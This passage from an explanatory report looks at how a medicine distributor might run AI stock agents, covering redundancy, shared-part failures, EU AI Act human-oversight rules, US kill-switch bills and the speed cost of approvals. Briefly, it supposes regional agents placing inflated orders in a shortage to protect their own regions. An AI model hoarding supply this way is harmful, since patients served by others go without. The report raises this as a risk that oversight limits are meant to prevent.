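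Dividing the system into four regional systems makes it much less likely that faults will affect all 200 depots in the same year, provided the regional systems fail independently. If any system has a 2 percent chance of a serious fault in a year, a single system has a 2 percent chance of a fault that affects every depot. With four independent systems, the chance that all of them have a fault in the same year is about one in 6 million, and unaffected regions can usually help the one with a fault. The average number of depots affected is four a year in both cases.

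Independence is hard to achieve. If the four systems share an AI model or a stock database, and half of all faults come from that shared part, the chance that all four fail rises to about one in a hundred. Hiring a different operator for each system does not help if they all rent the same model.

A short outage at OpenAI shows how a fault can spread through a shared part that seems unimportant. OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* (2025) explains that a faulty code change went to a group of computers that mainly managed low-priority work but also managed some of the work behind live services. One model became less reliable for outside software for about 20 minutes, and errors in ChatGPT's search rose for about 35. An interruption this short would hardly affect medicine depots, so the case provides little evidence about the size of the risk. But it shows that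 a company should look for hidden connections, for example by switching off each shared part during a drill to see which regions stop.

Separate systems can also work against each other. In a shortage, four agents may all place inflated orders with the same manufacturer, each to protect its own region. The regions therefore need one team of people to divide scarce medicines among them and a common data format, which the Soviet ministries' systems lacked.

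On balance, the distributor should use four systems with separate stock records and run one of them on a standard stock formula instead of an AI model. The region using the formula would keep working if the AI model failed, and the company could compare its results with those of the other regions. The formula might not do much worse than an AI model, since a program using such formulas beat four of the five AI models in the vending machine test.

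### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act has a rule on human oversight, and the European Commission's *Article 14* gives its current wording. Developers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people assigned to this task must be able to

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of their own tendency to trust its output too much
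- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state"

These measures must fit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which people use it. For the distributor, a safe state would have to be one in which the software has stopped and depots still receive medicines.

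These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in employment or critical infrastructure. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) gives a date of August 2, 2028. The Parliament's timeline, last updated on October 21, 2026, still shows both dates. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards for complying with the Act were late, with the first published only in October 2026.

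Most supply and allocation systems will probably remain outside Article 14 even then. *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists eight sensitive areas of use, and the supply of goods is not one of them. The European Commission's draft examples in *Critical Infrastructure* and *Essential Services*, along with its examples on employment, show where the boundary lies.

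| Area | High-risk | Outside the high-risk category |
|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure | Adjusting traffic lights to road traffic | Forecasting energy demand for an electricity grid |
| Employment | Assigning shifts to logistics workers ranked by their performance | Tracking parcels and alerting an employee to wrong routes |
| Essential services | Dividing limited home-care hours among eligible people | Assessing companies' claims for reimbursement |

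By these examples, the distributor's refills and purchases would fall outside the high-risk category. If the agent also assigned drivers' shifts based on their punctuality, that function would be high-risk. A system that ranked individual patients for scarce medicines on behalf of a public health service would probably be high-risk too.

In the draft, the Commission takes a narrow view of harm. For example, it accepts that a malfunction in a system that forecasts electricity grid imbalances could mislead companies in the market and affect the grid's stability, but it doesn't classify the system as high-risk because the link to the harm isn't direct. Allocation systems often cause harm indirectly, through the reactions of the people and companies that rely on them. The distributor should therefore use Article 14 as a checklist even if the law never requires it.

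In the United States, lawmakers have focused on the most advanced models. According to Stan, a House bill would let the secretary of homeland security order a dangerous AI system slowed down or shut down, while a Senate bill would leave the kill switch with the companies, but another senator blocked the Senate bill in September 2026. That month, California's governor told state officials to advance a kill switch for such models and to check regularly that it works. A company that depends on one of these models would need a fallback rule even if its own agent was working properly, because an order against the developer could stop the agent without warning.

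### The cost in speed

Companies buy autonomous systems partly for their speed. Gieger and Metzger write that detecting and responding to a disruption once took days and can now take minutes. One objection to requiring people to approve decisions is that the company would pay for automation and then lose its main benefit.

In the example, 40 proposed transfers and perhaps five purchases above a cap need approval each day, which is 0.7 percent of the agent's 6,190 daily decisions. Reviewing the transfers at five minutes each takes one pharmacist three hours and 20 minutes a day. If each proposal waits two hours for an answer and delivery takes two days, the approval step adds about 4 percent to the time the medicine takes to arrive.

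The objection is stronger when companies compete for the same supply. If a manufacturer announces that a factory has burned down, other distributors may buy the remaining stock before a buyer has read the agent's proposal. The company can prepare by giving the agent a one-day emergency limit of €60,000 per order for the affected medicine and having it message a buyer immediately. The agent should still buy no more than the company's usual share of the manufacturer's sales. If every distributor's agent tripled its orders, the fastest would buy all the remaining stock and other distributors' patients would go without. Gieger and Metzger argue that the faster agents can act, the more precisely a company must define who may decide what before a disruption.

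Some allocation decisions happen too fast for people to approve. Nobody can review each adjustment that keeps an electricity grid balanced from second to second, so automatic limits have to replace approval, and people have to set and test those limits beforehand.

The slow handover probably costs the distributor more than the approvals do. Its agent needs at least a year to reach full authority. If full automation would save €100,000 a month, the company gives up as much as €1.2 million over that year, though less if the agent already saves something at stages 2 and 3. If a failure across the whole network would cost €10 million, a handover that costs the full €1.2 million pays for itself only if it lowers the chance of that failure by at least 12 percentage points. A company could reasonably halve the waiting times if its agent already has a good record at a similar distributor. It should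 keep the halt drill, because that record is no evidence that the company's own staff can take over.
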